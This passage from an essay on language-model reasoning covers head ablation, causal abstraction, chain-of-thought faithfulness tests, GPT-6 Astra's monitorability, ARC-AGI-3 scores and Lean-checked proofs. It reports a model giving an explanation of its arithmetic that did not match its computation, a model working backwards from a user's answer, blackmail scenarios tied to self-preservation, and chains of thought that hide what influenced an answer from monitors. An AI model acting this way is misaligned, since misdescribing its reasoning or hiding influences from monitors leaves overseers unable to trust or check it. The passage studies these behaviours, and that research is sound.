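| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads. In Pythia, the chosen sets of induction heads and previous-token heads do not overlap. The previous-token heads only prepare the information that the induction heads use to find a match. A researcher who found only one set could still have called it the copying module, and the removal test would have seemed to confirm this. Similarly, a set of heads whose removal destroys deduction may only supply something that deduction needs.

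The intact models were right at most 5 per cent of the time, so the absolute drops in accuracy are small. But Xu also tested OLMoE on ordinary web text, where removing its induction heads hurt performance much more than removing random heads from the same layers.

Copying comes close to having a module in one respect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sorts attention heads into communities using only a model's weights. One community contained most of the induction heads, and replacing its outputs with averages removed virtually all copying in a test where a sequence of 128 random tokens appeared twice. The paper compared this community with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer, and the result held in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. A similar study of deduction would be stronger evidence than the existing ones because the researchers would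 not have selected the heads by their effect on the task.

Other results suggest that copying is more widely distributed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order, starting with those that seemed to copy least. The model's total capacity for copying declined almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little. Both findings could be right if many heads copy weakly but copying long random sequences depends mainly on one community.

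### What removal cannot show

Removing a head also changes the input to later layers. Suppose that one number in a head's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers were trained with values near 5, so setting the number to zero gives them an input that never occurred in training. They may then fail even if the small variation around 5 carried no useful information. Replacing the output with its average keeps the 5 and removes only the variation. Chen and colleagues used averages for this reason, whereas Nguyen and colleagues and Studdiford and Lupyan used zeros. Averages reduce the problem but do not solve it, because the model may never produce that combination of average outputs either.

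Comparing the results with those from removing random heads partly answers this objection, since random removal also produces unnatural activations. But the effects of removing different random sets can vary greatly. Xu removed several random sets from Pythia 1B, each with the same number of heads per layer as a larger set of induction heads. Accuracy on copying ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent across eight of these sets. Removing another set raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent, but further tests on some of its heads did not reproduce the effect. Because the effects vary so much, an average over the three random runs in Nguyen and colleagues may not be reliable. Their result for derivations is harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell almost to zero in all four models.

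Redundancy causes errors in the other direction. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, which it did with 84.3 per cent accuracy. Removing any one of four important heads lowered its accuracy to between 59.6 and 83.1 per cent, but removing all four lowered it to 15.1 per cent. Removing groups of heads solves this problem if the researcher has found the whole group, but a head they overlooked can keep the ability partly intact.

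Xu trained the same small model six times from different random starting weights. Each version learned the task, but the important heads varied between versions and were often in different layers. If the same is true of large models, a map of the heads that one model uses for deduction will not apply to another, even when both carry out the same steps.

Shared heads make it difficult to define a module. In Pythia 410M, one head attends mainly to the first token of the text, but removing it halves the model's accuracy on copying. A head can be necessary for both deduction and exam questions because it performs one operation that both need, or because it performs two unrelated operations. Removing the whole head cannot distinguish these cases. Activation patching can help, because researchers can change one premise of a problem and transfer only the resulting change in the head's output.

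Most of these experiments also leave out the MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues studied only attention because they took MLPs mainly to store facts. Chen and colleagues measured which layers' MLPs matter but not what those MLPs compute. Yet the hand-set Horn network needed its MLPs to test whether all premises were true. Even copying, which should depend mostly on attention, can suffer more from the loss of an MLP than from the loss of an induction head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the small model Pythia-70m, removing an MLP lowered a copying score by 2.16, while removing the strongest induction head lowered it by 1.41. The comparison is uneven because an MLP is a whole sublayer and a head is only part of one. But it shows that a search restricted to heads can miss components the ability depends on.

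### Matching an algorithm to a network

Removal can show that a model needs certain heads but not what algorithm they carry out. To identify the algorithm, researchers often use causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with intermediate results, such as "both premises are true", and map each result to part of the model's activations. They then replace that part with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

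Sutter and colleagues found a serious problem with this method in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They argue that if the map can take any form, it can match any algorithm to any neural network under fairly mild assumptions. With non-linear maps, they reached over 80 per cent accuracy even in untrained language models with random weights.

This is possible because a sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself. Suppose a model's activations differ for every combination of premises, but the model never works out whether both premises are true. A flexible map can assign the right value of "both premises are true" to each combination, making it look as if the model had computed that value. Vompa and Tammet had this problem in mind when they doubted that more flexible causal analysis would identify their model's algorithm.

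Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as a direction in the activations. A linear map can do much less of the computation itself. But this assumes that models store intermediate results linearly, so researchers could miss results stored in another way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because stricter maps may miss real computations while looser ones may find computations that are not there.

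To limit this problem, researchers can fit the same map to a network with random weights and count only the improvement that training brings. They can choose the map on some problems and test it on others with new symbols or a new format. They can also avoid fitted maps by patching the complete output of a head, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The result of Sutter and colleagues does not directly apply to such patching, but patching supports a weaker claim, that a head carries information a decision depends on. The researcher still has to infer the algorithm from the pattern of effects.

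### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares deduction, induction, abduction and analogy in one model. To do so, researchers could first find the most important heads for each kind of inference, using problems with the same names and format. They could then remove each set of heads in turn and test the model on all four kinds of inference, simple copying and general knowledge. As a control, they would also need to remove random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

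If each kind of inference has its own module, removing the heads selected for one kind should cause large losses only on that kind. If the inferences rely on shared lookups, each removal should harm several kinds, and probably copying as well. The loss on MMLU fits shared lookups, but exam questions may require some deduction. A third possibility is that "analogy" has no single set of heads to remove, since Yang and colleagues found that even antonyms and synonyms did not consistently rely on the same heads in Llama-3.1 70B. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples across many tasks, but they did not test whether it also impaired deduction.

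## What written reasoning and test results show

A model can make its reasoning explicit by writing out the steps. Suppose a text gives the facts A and B and the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D", and the model writes "A and B hold, so C. C holds, so D." Anyone can check each step against the rules without tools for reading activations. Each step also becomes input to the next, so written steps let a model solve problems too long for a single forward pass.

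### Three claims about a written derivation

It is easy to confuse three claims about such a text:

- The text is a valid argument. A reader who knows the rules can check this from the text alone.
- The text caused the answer. Checking this takes an experiment that changes the text and records whether the answer changes.
- The text accurately describes what the network computed. Checking this means examining the activations.

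A model's written reasoning can be valid without causing its answer. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network went through a phase in which it produced correct reasoning chains but often gave wrong final answers.

A model can also give a valid argument for its answer that misdescribes how it computed it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. In their trace, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation correctly justifies 95 but doesn't match the trace.

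In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the user mentioned getting 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. This looked like a forward calculation, but the trace showed that the model had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

### Cutting, altering and resampling the steps

The simplest way to test whether the text causes the answer is to cut it short. *LIFT* (2025) credits this test to Lanham and colleagues (2023). The researcher gives the model the question q and only the steps before step i, and compares the probability of the answer a with its probability after the full text r:

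sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, ..., rᵢ₋₁)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full text and 0.3 when the text stops before step 3, then s₃ is about 1.1. If the second probability is 0.88 instead, s₃ is only about 0.02, because the question and the first two steps had already made the answer almost as likely as the full text does.

A low score doesn't show why the later steps were unnecessary. The network may have worked them out in its layers, or the steps may only have repeated earlier ones. A high score shows that the model needed something after the cut, but that could be the extra positions rather than the words, since even blank tokens let a transformer do more computation. Replacing the removed steps with meaningless text of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

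Altering a step tests its content more directly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this on syntactic, logical and arithmetic tasks. For each solution, the researchers created up to five versions, each with an error at a different position, and deleted everything after the error. Otherwise, the model could correct the mistake later in the text, and the step would seem not to matter. They call the position where an error has the most influence the "reasoning horizon".

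But an error may lower the model's confidence because it makes the text confusing. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses a stricter criterion, under which each intervention must switch the model to a specific answer known in advance. For example, if a solution halves a total of 12 to get 6, changing the total to 20 should produce 10. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" worked on the same principle. The 2026 study also used the usual text-editing test on the same problems to measure how much the two tests disagree.

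Another drawback of edited steps is that the model would probably not have written them. To account for this, a control in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a different model write the next step, with instructions to make it logical and helpful. If such a step disturbs the answer, the cause is its style or origin, because the step should be correct.

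*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) uses resampling to avoid inserting text the model didn't write. The model continues from the same point many times, and the researcher compares continuations that contain a certain idea with those that don't. In decision-making tasks, edits from outside had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. A weak effect from an edited step is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores what it writes.

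Resampling also handles cases where a model may restate a deleted step a few lines later. Macar counts how many resamples it takes to remove a sentence's content, then measures how the output changes when that content is completely absent. In a case study of scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on that decision, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

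### Fewer written steps in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a second model can tell from the first model's chain of thought what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. This depends partly on how accurately the chain of thought describes the computation, but the second model can also misread an accurate description.

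OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease to shorter chains of thought. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but in two it did not. In one of those two, on health questions, an added piece of information shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that information. Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the influence was sometimes visible in the answer but not in the reasoning before it.

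Astra also relies less on written reasoning. With it switched off, Astra completed far more tasks than earlier models, including some where it had to answer immediately with a number. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can handle without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. When a model works without a chain of thought, inference has to take place in its activations, so readers of the text can't follow it.

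In another test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else while answering. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, which shows that a model's text can have little to do with its answer. But this question mainly requires recalling a fact. When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the necessary steps in unrelated text. Written steps are therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer when it can't solve the problem without them.

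Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which don't have to write out their intermediate results. The safety experts it quoted worried mostly that other companies would take the technique further. Astra is also better at writing its chain of thought in whatever style a user demands, but OpenAI doesn't attribute this change to the architecture. When chains were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this ability increased together with the ability to do without written reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause.

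### Altered arithmetic and long puzzles

For several years, people who argued that language models can't reason relied on tests the models failed. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and their accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent when a problem contained an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the reasoning steps in their training data.

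Critics replied that new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and that small drops in accuracy may be due to chance. A solver may also assume that a detail in a school problem is there for a reason. These replies are more convincing for the changed numbers than for the kiwi question, because nothing in that question suggests that small kiwis don't count.

A second Apple paper, The Illusion of Thinking (2025) by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, tested models that write long chains of thought before they answer. It used puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models also wrote less, although they had room for more, and giving them the solution method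 didn't prevent the collapse.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs require 32,767 moves, too many for the models' output limits. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when he asked for one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the paper also had no solution, yet models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them.

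The output limit explains failures only on the longest puzzles. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, which fit into about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but some models already failed at that size. Small errors may account for this. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,023 moves without an error in only 36 per cent of attempts. Such a model can apply the rule, but not reliably. Webb and colleagues explained GPT-4's trouble with rearranged alphabets in the same way. This unreliability is still a weakness, since one wrong step makes a deduction invalid.

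Neither paper tested current models. Apple released its arithmetic templates, so newer models may have trained on them, and a high score today would be weak evidence of reasoning. Contests with new problems are more informative. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). But olympiad problems contain few irrelevant details, so they don't directly test the weakness that the kiwi problem exposed.

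### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer successor to the puzzle tests. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and then plan a solution. This requires both induction and deduction, and probably abduction when a move has an unexpected result. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores under two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

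| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The fair comparison between models uses the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. Sol's low score was also partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with its reasoning retained and the conversation condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

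Astra's notes are an example of explicit inference. Astra wrote each game's mechanics as compact rules and its own plans as ordered steps, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With the Provider Adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it wasn't finding solutions by trying everything.

ARC Prize did not alter the notes to see whether Astra's moves changed accordingly. The gap between the harnesses suggests that the hidden state contains something useful that the notes leave out. But the Provider Adapter also changes how the model handles long conversations, so the cause is uncertain. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

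### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a stricter test of deduction because a proof is either valid or not, but someone has to check it. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without experts. The company has since published many results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

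In the largest release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts of new results from an unreleased model. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

The remaining results need more caution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one and a construction the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

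Lean takes a formal statement and a formal proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If a proof used the rule "if A and B, then C" to get from A to C without establishing B, Lean would reject it. It would also reject a faithful translation of the proof with the wrong sign. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they sounded, so an accepted proof is much stronger evidence of valid deduction than an exam score.

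People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they wanted to prove. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI had not supplied. That disagreement is about what the statement means, so running the code again can't settle it.

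A formal proof may also differ from the written one beside it, and checking the formal proof does not verify the written one. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

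A proof checker also doesn't record how an argument was found. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Combining them may have required analogy, or the model may have tried many combinations until one worked, and Lean would accept the result in either case. The Navier-Stokes proof led to a dispute about how it was found. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Checking that the proof is valid doesn't settle this dispute.

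### From a result to a mechanism

One reliable success refutes the claim that a system cannot do a task. The 2026 results refute the claims that systems built on language models can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game or produce long, valid proofs of new theorems. A failure is much weaker evidence that a system cannot do a task, because the system may succeed with a different harness or a longer output limit.

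A correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it, however. Geerts and colleagues' small transformers, for example, could answer the same questions either by copying or by using a stored order. There are more possibilities with a large system, which might derive a proof step by step, adapt one from its training data, or write thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes a check.

The system may also include more than the network. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a program called maze_solver.py for a maze game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model supplied the mathematical arguments for an earlier set of ten results, while the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs.

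For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released summaries of some of the reasoning but, according to IBTimes Australia, not the prompts or the model's name. Without the full reasoning and the weights, outside researchers can check the proofs but can't alter a step or remove an attention head to see how the model produced them.
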